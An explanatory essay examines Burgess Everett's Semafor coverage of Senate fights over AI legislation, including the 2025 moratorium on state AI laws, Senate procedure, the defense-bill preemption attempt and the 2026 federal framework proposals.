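# Burgess Everett's reporting on Senate fights over AI legislation

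## Burgess Everett and the work of a Senate reporter

Burgess Everett is an American journalist who covers the United States Senate as congressional bureau chief at Semafor, a news outlet launched in October 2022. He previously held the same post at Politico. Senate reporters write about whatever the chamber is fighting over, which in 2025 and 2026 included artificial intelligence. Congress had passed no general AI law, but a number of states had written their own. Some Republicans in Congress, with White House support, tried to stop the states from enforcing those laws, first through a budget bill and then through a defense bill. In 2026, senators of both parties negotiated over AI safety bills. Everett covered these fights as news, and the opinions about AI in his stories are those of the senators he quotes.

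According to the hiring announcement that Semafor (2024) published on June 13, 2024, Everett began covering the Senate in 2013. Before that, he covered transportation policy for Politico and worked there as a producer, after jobs at The Gazette in Maryland and the Portland Press Herald in Maine. He was to start at Semafor that September as its first congressional bureau chief. Semafor also announced that day in *Principals* (2024), its Washington newsletter, that he would be working with the newsletter's staff. Everett said he liked Semafor's approach and was "eager to let the reporting speak for itself."

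AI is a small part of Everett's work. During the 2026 campaign, his author page at Semafor listed five recent stories, four about elections and one about Republican senators who wanted tougher sanctions on Russia. When Brian Lehrer interviewed him for *Friday Morning Politics*, a program on the New York public radio station WNYC, Lehrer read out headlines about President Trump's voting bill and the war with Iran. In 2025, Everett appeared on the CONTROL podcast episode *All Eyes on the Senate Feat. Burgess Everett* to discuss the Republican tax and spending bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The hosts asked whether John Thune, the Senate majority leader, could get it through.

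It is harder to establish what, if anything, Everett wrote about AI before 2025. WNYC lists five radio appearances by him between 2015 and 2024, on subjects such as surveillance law, impeachment and the August recess, and none on AI. Five radio segments are limited evidence of what he wrote over a decade, and they don't show whether he wrote for Politico about the AI forums that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held for senators in 2023.

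### What congressional reporting is

Congressional news reporting covers what members of Congress say about legislation, how many will vote for it and when it can come to a vote. Everett's *AI regulation delays plague Congress* (December 9, 2025) is typical. In under 200 words, it quotes three Republican senators, Steve Daines of Montana, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. Everett wrote that a proposed federal bar on state AI laws divided their party, and all three senators wanted Congress to act on AI. The story reports where some senators stand but doesn't describe any state law or AI system.

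Technology reporters usually start with companies and what they build. Ashley Gold, Semafor's senior tech correspondent, opened *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) with lawmakers' alarm at a warning from a researcher resigning from Anthropic, an AI developer. Gold then turned to which bill had a chance of passing, a congressional reporter's question. So the two beats overlap, and later that month Everett and Gold co-wrote two articles on the Senate's AI talks.

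Everett's reporting is better evidence than policy analysis or opinion writing on whether the pause on state AI laws could pass, but readers who want to know whether it was wise have to read those other kinds of work. Policy analysts judge a measure's merits. When Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas agreed on a shorter pause in June 2025, the think tank R Street gave its verdict in the title of its commentary, *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. Opinion writers argue for a side, often their own. Blackburn soon dropped the deal and helped defeat the pause, then published *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), which presented the result as a victory for children, creators and conservatives.

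A named quotation shows what position a senator took in public on a given day, but not how the senator will vote, and senators who talk to reporters usually hope to influence the outcome. Unnamed sources are harder to weigh. For *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, published on December 1, 2025, Everett relied on "a person familiar with the matter" for an account of a White House push to put the bar on state AI laws into the defense bill. Readers cannot judge that person's motives. However, StateScoop, which covers technology in state government, reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had already said publicly that House Republican leaders were looking at such language.

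### How Semafor labels news and analysis

Semafor designed its article format to separate reporting from the reporter's opinion. In *What is a Semaform, anyway?* (2022), Gina Chua, then the outlet's executive editor, explained that the format divides an article into labeled sections. "The News" contains the undisputed facts. "The Reporter's View" contains the reporter's analysis, and its heading often uses the reporter's first name. "Room for Disagreement" presents a counterargument, "The View From" offers another perspective, and "Notable" points to good work from other outlets. Chua said conventional articles weave fact and analysis so closely that readers struggle to tell them apart. Ben Smith (2022), Semafor's editor-in-chief, gave the same reason on launch day and thought the separation was probably the company's riskiest move, according to the Free Speech Center's *Semafor news site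 makes its debut, intent on reinventing news*.

Stories on Everett's beat may also be labeled "The Scoop" or "Exclusive." Jon Allsop noted in *Semaform and function*, a 2022 review for the *Columbia Journalism Review*, that "The Scoop" can replace "The News" as the heading of the factual part. In newsrooms, a scoop is a story that an outlet gets before its rivals. "Exclusive" appears before the headline and means much the same, that the outlet has something others lack. Gold's article on the safety bill has both labels. Neither label indicates how big the news is, and an exclusive can consist of a few interviews that no other outlet has.

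Everett also writes labeled analysis. In the "Burgess's view" section of Semafor's *How Thune is running the machine McConnell built*, he judged that Thune's honeymoon was still going six months into the Congress. He shares such a section with a colleague in Semafor's *Republican senators begin their battle against MAGA primary challengers*, and another in Semafor's *Congress descends into 'circular firing squad'*, which begins: "The wheels are coming off of this Congress." In all three, he gives opinions on how well politicians are doing their jobs and does not assess AI policy.

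Everett's two December 2025 stories on AI don't label any passage as his view. Both carry the "Exclusive" tag and consist of a few plain paragraphs, without the headings that Chua described. They still include interpretation. On December 9 Everett called Trump's plan for an executive order against state AI laws "a clear message to Congress," and wrote that "the whole imbroglio can be traced back to congressional inaction." He doesn't quote a senator as the source of either statement, although Rounds makes the second point in his own words directly afterward. On December 1 Everett predicted that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute block the defense bill.

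Allsop had doubted from the start that the separation could hold. Some of the first "view" sections read to him like more reporting. His larger objection, which CJR printed, was that a reporter already uses analysis in choosing which story to write and which facts to put at its center. Everett's short AI items partly support him, since they mix judgments and facts in the same paragraphs. But those judgments are about Congress, such as that lawmakers were slow or that leaders would protect a defense bill. They are compatible with any opinion on whether states should regulate AI, so they don't show what Everett thinks about it.

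### How bills move in the Senate

Much of what Everett reports depends on procedure, because the Senate's rules determine how many senators it takes to stop a bill. The Senate has 100 members and can pass a bill by simple majority, but it usually needs 60 votes to end debate first, so 41 senators can block most legislation. The terms below describe the usual steps for passing a bill and the ways to bypass them.

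**Markup.** Most bills go first to a committee. At a markup, the committee's members propose and vote on amendments, then vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The chair decides when to hold a markup and will often wait if there is no agreement. In September 2026, Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that there was no deal yet on a bipartisan AI safety bill and that he was frustrated by the delay.

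A senator can ask for unanimous consent to pass a measure at once, without the usual debate and recorded votes. This is the fastest route to passage and the easiest to block, because a single objection stops it. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try it in September 2026 for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies, rather than the government, would control. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, on the morning of the attempt, that Kennedy did not know whether anyone would object.

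Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, without first finding 60 votes to end debate. Republicans used it for the 2025 megabill. A party with a narrow majority can pass a bill this way on its own, but a handful of defections can defeat it. Disputes within the party therefore matter more, which is one reason a reporter counts individual Republicans so closely.

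The Byrd Rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, keeps provisions without a real budget effect out of reconciliation bills. Without this limit, senators could use reconciliation to get any policy around the 60-vote threshold. A provision that affects spending or revenue can still break the rule if that effect is merely incidental to the policy. Any senator can challenge a provision, and the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on procedure, gives an opinion on whether it breaks the rule. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

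The moratorium on state AI laws, a proposal to bar states from enforcing them for a fixed number of years, shows how this affects the drafting of a bill. A ban on enforcing state laws is regulation and has little to do with the budget, so Cruz tied it to federal grants for AI and broadband. States that regulated AI would put money at risk, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). That gave the provision a budget effect and its opponents a new complaint. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that in late June 2025 the parliamentarian was reviewing whether the condition applied to only a $500 million fund or to all $42 billion of the federal broadband program.

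The law limits the hours of debate on a reconciliation bill but not the number of amendments senators can offer. When debate time runs out, they hold a "vote-a-rama," voting on the remaining amendments one after another, often through the night, before the vote on final passage. In one such session on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the megabill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) and *Senate strikes AI regulation ban from budget bill* (2025) by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group. The minority party can use these sessions to force votes that senators facing reelection would prefer to avoid. In their Semafor article on the "circular firing squad," Everett and a colleague listed two more vote-a-ramas among the drawbacks of a Republican plan to fund closed agencies through reconciliation.

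A **must-pass bill** is one that Congress passes nearly every year because almost nobody in either party wants to be responsible for its failure. The usual example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy. A measure that could not pass alone has a better chance inside such a bill, because voting against it means voting against the whole package. In June 2024, as the House prepared to vote on amendments to the NDAA, Semafor's newsletter warned that the bill might become a "Christmas tree" of controversial amendments. Heritage Action, a conservative advocacy group, was threatening to oppose the bill unless it barred the Defense Department from paying for travel to obtain abortions. In late 2025, supporters of overriding state AI laws also tried to use the NDAA to pass their measure.

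The lame duck is the period after a November election when the old Congress keeps meeting until the new one begins in January. Members who have lost or are retiring still vote, and a party about to lose its majority still has it. Leaders often push unfinished business into this period, but time is short and must-pass bills take up much of it. In September 2026 Cruz told Everett and Gold that any markup of the safety bill "would have to be during a lame duck." Two weeks earlier, Kennedy had told them that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the lame duck too.

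## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws in the budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to the budget bill that would have stopped states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. Senators rewrote it several times in June to satisfy Senate rules and their colleagues, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Everett covered the bill through its last week in the Senate, mostly as a fight over Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. His articles and newsletter items from that week mention the AI clause twice.

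### How the moratorium changed

*Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press article from May 16, reported that the moratorium had surprised people who follow the technology industry and outraged state governments. The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote, 215–214. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the House text covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce." It exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. Automated decision systems can include software that screens job applicants or loan requests, so the moratorium would have applied to much more than chatbots.

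Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, counted about 450 words in the clause. At least one member who voted for the bill had missed it. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security."

The legal blog Inside Global Tech (2025) warned on May 14 that the clause could fail the Byrd Rule in the Senate. Republicans on the Commerce Committee released a new version on June 5. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, it kept the ten-year term but tied it to $500 million in new funding for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program, which pays for internet service in places that lack it.

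Under this version, a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money. Split evenly among 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a large state might well have refused. The pressure on states would have been much greater if the condition had turned out to cover the whole $42 billion program.

Axios (2025) obtained the text that the parliamentarian approved and reported on June 23 that "temporary pause" had replaced the earlier draft's "moratorium." The pause would still have lasted ten years. Three days later, the law firm Mintz called the approval a big step in its bulletin *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025), but considered the outcome uncertain because senators still opposed the measure itself.

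Cruz and Blackburn negotiated the last version and announced their deal on the night of Sunday, June 29. It cut the pause to five years and made the $500 million available only to states that did not regulate AI in that time, according to Punchbowl News' *Up next for the Senate*, a newsletter on Congress. The deal also had exemptions, and Blackburn said states could go on protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals." One exemption was for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, championed by Nashville's country music industry, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent.

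Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that, according to critics, even with these exemptions states could not enforce any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law on AI companions for children applies only to AI, so a company could argue that it burdens AI disproportionately. The deal may therefore have protected fewer state laws than its list of exemptions suggested. In *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025), the Consumer Federation of America called the new wording worse than the ten-year version.

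### The arguments for and against it

Supporters mainly argued that companies could not cope with a patchwork of state laws. In a May 27 newsletter, Axios (2025) reported that 48 states had introduced AI bills that year and 26 had enacted more than 75 measures, citing a count by an organization of state legislatures. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company could comply with 50 sets of rules. Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. Inside Global Tech suggested that Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, might also favor the House approach, although he had signed one of the best-known state AI laws.

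The rules probably varied less than the number of bills suggests, because Axios also found that many states were copying one another and several had used Colorado's law as a model.

Supporters also said that state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. This argument is stronger for some laws than for others. The state measures that Axios listed dealt with deepfakes, copyright, whistleblowers and algorithmic transparency, among other subjects. A broad duty to test or document AI systems could plausibly delay American developers, but it is harder to see how a law against deepfakes would hurt their ability to compete with China.

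Many opponents were Republicans who thought the decision belonged to the states. Greene called the clause "a violation of state rights" in a post that The Dispatch described as the first significant opposition from a Republican member. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former press secretary to Trump, led a letter against it from a majority of Republican governors.

Some opponents were concerned about child safety and had no interest in federalism. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity." Many opponents distrusted large technology companies, and nonprofit groups called the clause "a giveaway to Big Tech." Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the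 Commerce Committee, thought the five-year deal was no better. Her office argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that the deal would let Meta and TikTok escape lawsuits by parents, school districts and states.

Much of the disagreement was over whether states should have to wait for Congress. No version of the clause replaced state laws with a federal standard. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said it offered "nothing in return at the federal level." Blackburn's position was similar, and narrower than a defense of states' rights. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) includes her full statement, in which she said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's online safety and privacy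 that would override them. Supporters of the pause could reply that state laws were multiplying in the meantime.

### Why a narrow majority became 99–1

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 members on the Democratic side. An amendment fails on a tie, so if all 47 voted to remove the AI clause, they would have needed four Republicans to join them. Three Democratic amendments failed by 50–50 votes in the same session, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). They concerned a school scholarship program, airport lease payments and money for the White House budget office.

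Blackburn and Hawley were two of the four Republicans that opponents needed. Punchbowl News reported, without naming them, that several others had resisted Cruz's original text. Axios (2025) reported on July 1 that some thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. Cruz had to keep the number of defectors to three, and Blackburn, as the leader of the resistance, was the natural person to bargain with.

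For about a day, this seemed to have worked. Punchbowl News wrote that Republicans "might have solved" the floor problem posed by the AI clause, though it still expected Democrats to force a vote. On Monday afternoon, with the vote-a-rama under way, Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025) described Republicans as closer to keeping what it called a "voluntary freeze." Blackburn dropped the deal that night. She said its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to remove the whole clause.

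*US Senate drops plan to block state AI laws* (Whitford, 2025) reports that Cruz told the Senate the compromise had collapsed. He said that it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement." He blamed outside interests, including China, California's governor Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien pointed out that Cruz left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed it.

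Cruz then withdrew the compromise, urged senators to remove the clause and voted to do so himself. This probably explains most of the 99 votes to remove it. Without Blackburn, Cruz no longer expected to win, and Republicans who liked the pause couldn't save it by voting no. A no vote would only have put them on record against most of their party's governors and against grieving parents. This explanation is inferred from the order of events, since Brown and O'Brien don't quote any of the other Republicans on why they voted to remove the clause.

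The 99–1 result is a poor measure of how many senators opposed limiting state AI laws. Cruz withdrew the five-year version, so the Senate never voted on it, and nobody can check the claim that it would have passed easily. Senators removed the ten-year version, which had lost its sponsor by then. Tillis cast the only vote to keep it, although he opposed the megabill. Brown and O'Brien gave no reason for his vote.

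The Senate held 43 recorded votes in that session, and Blackburn's amendment was the only amendment to win one without Vice President JD Vance breaking a tie. Inside Privacy, another legal blog, reported that the vote-a-rama lasted 27 hours. The House passed the Senate's bill on July 3 by 218 votes to 214, and Trump signed it the next day.

### What Everett reported in the last week

On June 26, Semafor (2025) led its *Principals* newsletter with Everett's report of a "rebellion" by Republican senators. The senators complained about Medicaid cuts, rural hospitals and the rush to finish by July 4. Susan Collins of Maine told Semafor she wanted $100 billion to help stabilize rural hospitals.

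Everett and his colleague Shelby Talcott wrote a longer article that day, Semafor's *Congress melts down over meeting Trump's 'big, beautiful' deadline* (2025). It says the parliamentarian had ruled against two Medicaid provisions, but doesn't mention that she had cleared the AI pause a few days earlier. In the section labeled as their view, the reporters told readers not to be surprised if Trump replaced the July 4 deadline with a new one. He signed the bill on July 4.

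Everett's main item in the June 27 newsletter was again about Medicaid. One senator told him the bill was "like yogurt, not wine," meaning leaders would hold the vote as soon as they could. Semafor (2025) also carried an AI story by another reporter in that issue, about an Anthropic program to study AI's effects on the economy.

The AI clause first appears on June 28, in *Republicans steamroll toward final vote on Trump's tax and spending cuts bill* (Everett, 2025), which lists it near the end among the provisions that senators might remove and says it could go "on a bipartisan vote." Hawley told Everett, "I just hate that language," and said that Blackburn was leading the effort against it. The article adds that Democrats would have to stay united and win over four Republicans to change the bill. This coverage, published three days before the vote, runs to three short paragraphs and omits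 the text of the clause, its link to broadband money and the arguments on either side.

Semafor's June 30 newsletter, sent the morning after Cruz and Blackburn made their deal, does not mention it. Semafor (2025) reported that Medicaid dominated the final stage of the bill. Everett wrote that an amendment by Rick Scott of Florida could decide whether Republicans supported the bill. The amendment would have reduced federal payments to states that had expanded Medicaid.

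On July 1, with the vote-a-rama still going, Everett wrote that it was unclear what the final bill would look like or which 50 Republicans would support it. But his one sentence on AI reported that 99 senators had voted in "one decisive move" to remove the provision on state regulation (Semafor, 2025).

The Senate passed the megabill at 12:02 that afternoon. Less than half an hour later, Semafor published Everett's (2025) interview with Majority Leader John Thune, *How John Thune got Trump's bill out of trouble*. Thune discussed Medicaid, the votes of Collins and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, Tillis's retirement and the difficulty of working with a president who takes calls from any senator. AI doesn't come up in the article or in the summary that Semafor (2025) ran the next day.

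Everett may also have written about the moratorium in May or early June, so he mentioned it at least twice over the whole episode. Other outlets covered it earlier and in more detail. The Associated Press published a full story on the House clause six weeks before Everett's June 28 article. Axios reported Hawley's and Blackburn's doubts in May, obtained the revised Senate text on June 23 and led the next day's newsletter with the split among Republicans. However, Axios (2025) ran that item in a newsletter that specializes in technology policy. One of the newsletter's writers was Ashley Gold, who later moved to Semafor and worked with Everett on the 2026 stories.

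Punchbowl News is a fairer comparison, because it covers Congress in general and competes with *Principals* for the same morning readers. On June 30 it also put Medicaid and the Scott amendment ahead of AI, but it ran four paragraphs on the deal, covering its terms, its exemptions and the remaining opposition.

### Whether the AI clause could have sunk the bill

Republican leaders could lose three of their 53 senators and still pass the megabill with Vance's vote, and they lost three. None of the three opposed the bill because of AI. As Everett had reported beforehand, Tillis and Collins objected to the Medicaid cuts, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to the increase in the debt ceiling.

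The AI dispute threatened the bill less than it seemed to, as Hawley's position shows. He said he hated the language, but in the same article he said he would vote for the final bill. Opponents of the AI clause could remove it by amendment and then support what was left. Senators who wanted different Medicaid cuts had no such simple fix, because any change that satisfied one group of Republicans risked losing another. When the Senate voted on whether to take up the bill, four conservatives kept the vote open for more than three hours while they bargained with party leaders, according to Axios' *Senate ekes out late-night win on Trump's "big, beautiful bill"* (2025).

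Everett's focus on the Scott amendment has a more mixed record. On June 30 he told readers to expect a big vote on it, but he wrote afterward that the amendment "split the conference badly, and never got a vote." Still, Thune's promise to support it had persuaded Ron Johnson of Wisconsin to change his vote and let the bill reach the floor. The AI clause played no comparable part in getting the bill through.

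The case for giving AI more weight is stronger in the House. Greene had said that she would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium, and on June 26 the conservative news site The Daily Signal published *Could Artificial Intelligence Regulation Fight Doom ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’?* (Caldwell 2025). The final House vote was 218–214, so Greene and one ally could have defeated the bill by switching from yes to no and producing a tie. However, members often threaten to oppose a bill and then vote for it, and Punchbowl News assumed that Trump "can and will flip her." The Senate removed the moratorium before the final House vote, so her threat was never tested.

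Everett was right to treat AI as a side issue in a story about whether the Senate would pass the megabill, but his coverage barely explained the 99–1 vote against the moratorium. The events behind the vote would have made a good congressional story: a committee chairman made a deal with his main opponent, reported that the president approved of it, and lost it within about a day. The deal also suggested that support for overriding state laws was wider than one vote in a hundred, which made the idea's return in the defense bill that autumn less surprising. Someone who read only Everett's July 1 item would have learned that nearly every senator voted against the clause, but not that it had seemed likely to survive the day before.

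## Federal preemption after the moratorium failed

When 99 senators voted against the moratorium, they rejected one form of federal preemption (federal law overriding state law). The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI but created no federal rules. Congress can also preempt state laws by replacing them with a national standard, and some senators who had fought the moratorium were open to that. Since then, much of the argument over preemption has been about how strong such a standard would have to be and how much state law it should displace.

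### What senators meant by a federal standard

A federal standard can be a ceiling, which forbids states to go further, or a floor, which lets them add stricter rules. If Congress required chatbot companies to check their users' ages, for example, a state could still ban companion chatbots for minors under a floor but not under a ceiling. Only a ceiling would give companies the single set of rules they have asked for. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who works on children's online safety, told The Daily Signal in 2026 that she would "prefer to see a floor rather than a ceiling" in that area.

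Senators who called for national rules did not always say which kind they wanted. In early December 2025, Hawley told Fox News he agreed with people who wanted Congress to "create one standard," and suggested starting with a ban on chatbots for minors. He didn't say whether states could then go further. Blackburn's spokesperson said the senator wanted a federal framework to protect "children, consumers, creators, and conservatives." Three months later, Blackburn released a draft that would override some state laws. She is the clearest case of a senator who accepts preemption only with a federal standard.

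Not every opponent of the moratorium supported federal rules. Ron Johnson, who had also worked to block it, told Fox News that the country would be "far better off if we passed a lot fewer laws." He doubted that Congress could write an AI framework he would be comfortable with, and he distrusted the experts because they had "vested interests."

### The attempt to use the defense bill

In the law journal article *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) called the July vote a clear rejection of the moratorium but argued that the debate had revealed lasting pressure to centralize authority. That pressure was visible again within five months. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, news outlets reported on November 17, 2025, that House Republican leaders were considering preemption language for that year's defense bill, the NDAA. Trump backed the idea on social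 media the next day, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." However, the proposal that Semafor and Everett described was another moratorium.

Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states’ ability to regulate AI* (2025) followed on November 19. It is not clear whether Everett wrote it. Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he would "absolutely" try to keep the moratorium out of the defense bill, though he expected party leaders to settle the matter. He wanted states to take the lead because Washington had been unable to produce suitable legislation. A person familiar with the negotiations called the moratorium a "red line" for Democrats.

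Democrats had more power over the defense bill than over the megabill, which Republicans could pass alone. Both parties and both chambers negotiate the final version, so firm Democratic opposition could keep a provision out even if Republicans agreed on it.

According to the article, White House officials repeated the argument that state laws were slowing AI and helping China catch up, and they blamed lobbying by AI safety organizations for some of those laws. One source said Trump might issue an executive order if the defense bill did not include the moratorium, but a White House official dismissed that as speculation.

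On December 1, Everett reported that House Republican leaders wanted the moratorium in the bill at Trump's request, but that some Republicans disliked it and most Democrats opposed it. He also wrote that Trump might act against state laws on his own if Congress left the moratorium out. Semafor had already reported the possibility of an order in November.

The attempt ended almost immediately. Thune told reporters that week that the moratorium was "controversial, as you know," and that the White House was looking for something that "preserves states' rights." On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption. Tech Policy Press reported that Congress later passed the bill with provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Everett had correctly predicted that leaders would not let the AI dispute keep the bill from passing.

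### Everett's account of congressional inaction

Everett's December 9 article appeared after the defense bill fight and before Trump signed his order. It contains a short argument about how the dispute arose, which can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Congress has not passed a law regulating AI.
2. States have therefore passed their own.
3. Those state laws have led to demands that Washington block them.
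4. If Congress does not make policy, the president will.

Nobody disputes that Congress had passed no general AI law, but it is harder to establish that states acted for that reason. Everett supports this explanation with a quotation from Rounds, who said states were acting because "Congress is slow in getting something done for the country." Reed had said much the same in November. Rounds wanted Congress to take over and Reed wanted to leave states free to act, so their agreement makes the explanation more credible. But both were describing other people's motives, and states might have regulated AI even if Congress had moved first. Houchin thinks states should be able to do so because they are "way more nimble" than the federal government in responding to parents.

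Everett implies, but does not state, why state laws led to demands to block them. The White House concerns reported in Semafor's November article explain the connection, as does the companies' complaint about a patchwork of rules. Both show that influential people believed the laws were slowing AI development, but not that they were right.

The argument is weakest on what counts as congressional action. Congress had set no national rules, but the Senate had voted down the moratorium on state laws in July, and congressional leaders had just kept it out of the defense bill. Trump's planned order was a response to those refusals as much as to delay. Everett's phrase "congressional inaction" covers both the missing rules and the rejected moratorium, although a senator could regret the lack of rules and still welcome the moratorium's defeat.

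Hawley told Everett, "We shouldn't be doing a moratorium. We should be doing something, though." Daines said senators had "very thoughtful views on both sides" and that he would rather see Congress settle the matter, but he doesn't take a side in the article. Rounds wanted action "at the congressional level" but did not say what it should be. All three thought Congress should decide, but that did not amount to agreement on a bill.

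*Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, an analysis published the same month by the AI policy publication Transformer, blamed the failure more on what preemption's backers offered than on slowness in Congress. It said Scalise and Cruz had twice pushed for preemption "without a meaningful federal standard," which united child-safety groups, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and the left in opposition. Transformer predicted that the industry would have to concede far more in a third attempt.

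Everett's own explanation was that Trump did not get the moratorium in the defense bill because it "divides the GOP." The two accounts are compatible, since Republicans were divided partly over the lack of federal rules. But Everett's December 9 article leaves out the Democrats, whose opposition he had mentioned eight days earlier. Even a united Republican Party would have had to overcome that opposition.

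Democrats had a procedural advantage, but they also objected to the substance of Trump's proposal. In 2026 several of their leaders told MLex, a regulatory news service, that he was not proposing enough federal regulation to fill the gap that preemption would leave. Representative Ted Lieu of California made an argument similar to Reed's that June, saying that until Congress acts, "you're going to have to have states do this in the meantime." Lieu's explanation of why states legislate matches Everett's, but his conclusion is the opposite of the White House's.

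### Trump's executive order

Trump signed the order later in December. In it, he directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules and threatened to withhold federal money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The administration also directly pressured Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration had to persuade states or beat them in court. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group that favors preemption by Congress, pointed out that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time and that plaintiffs have to prove the law unconstitutional. In Colorado, the Justice Department had relied on a suit by the AI company xAI, and the foundation expected the department to have a harder time bringing cases on its own.

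In March, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that fear of angering the White House was discouraging Republican legislators in several states from pursuing AI safety bills. The administration was then preparing a list of "onerous" state laws. By mid-June, however, states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

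### The proposals of 2026

Everett had written that Trump's unilateral move "could prompt action" in Congress. Several proposals followed. In the first, a legislative framework released on March 20, the White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and also addressed child safety, copyright and liability. The law firm Proskauer noted that the administration wanted the framework enacted by the end of the year.

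At about the same time, Blackburn released a 291-page discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that it would override at least some state AI laws with a national standard while preserving some state consumer protection powers. A week later, Cantwell said in a statement to AI & Tech Brief that she was "committed" to developing a federal standard (*Cantwell signals openness on AI framework*, 2026). She wanted one that gave the public "genuine assurance that AI is safe to use." Her statement left open how the standard would treat state laws.

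A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, came out on June 4. Their Great American AI Act would require safety audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. In return, Semafor reported, it would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

The draft was a fair test of Transformer's explanation because it paired preemption with federal safety rules. The industry had already made concessions, as Transformer had predicted, with OpenAI now urging Congress to build on state laws, including a relatively strong one in Illinois. But the safety rules did not win over many critics of preemption. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call (2026) that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." Bullock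 (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced AI, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

Transformer was therefore right that preemption needed a federal standard, but a standard alone was not enough. Critics also compared the scope of the federal rules with that of the state laws they would replace. A bill about catastrophic risk does little for someone worried about chatbots and children if it also overrides state laws on that subject.

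Blackburn negotiated with the White House over a trade, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (June 8, 2026). The White House would support the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with deepfakes, in exchange for preemption of some state AI laws. Her office said the package was "subject-matter" preemption, not "blanket pre-emption," meaning that only the topics it covered would be off limits to state regulation. The trade was consistent with her 2025 demand that federal protections for children come first.

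It also created new opponents. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, urged the administration to abandon it because it thought the child safety bills would restrict speech online. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that lawmakers, advocates and some administration officials were resisting the combination by June 24. In July, Trump met Cruz and Blackburn but did not give her package his final endorsement, according to IAPP. Cruz was reportedly considering a markup on July 29 but had not scheduled one.

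Everett does not appear to have covered the signing of the December order, the March proposals or the June negotiations. In early June, two of his Semafor colleagues wrote about the industry's lobbying and reported that Republican efforts to quickly override state laws seemed to have lost momentum. When they asked Cantwell whether Congress could pass something in 2026, she answered, "It's June." In a section labeled as their view, they wrote that a deal that year was hard to imagine and attributed the 2025 defeat to Republican opposition, as Everett had.

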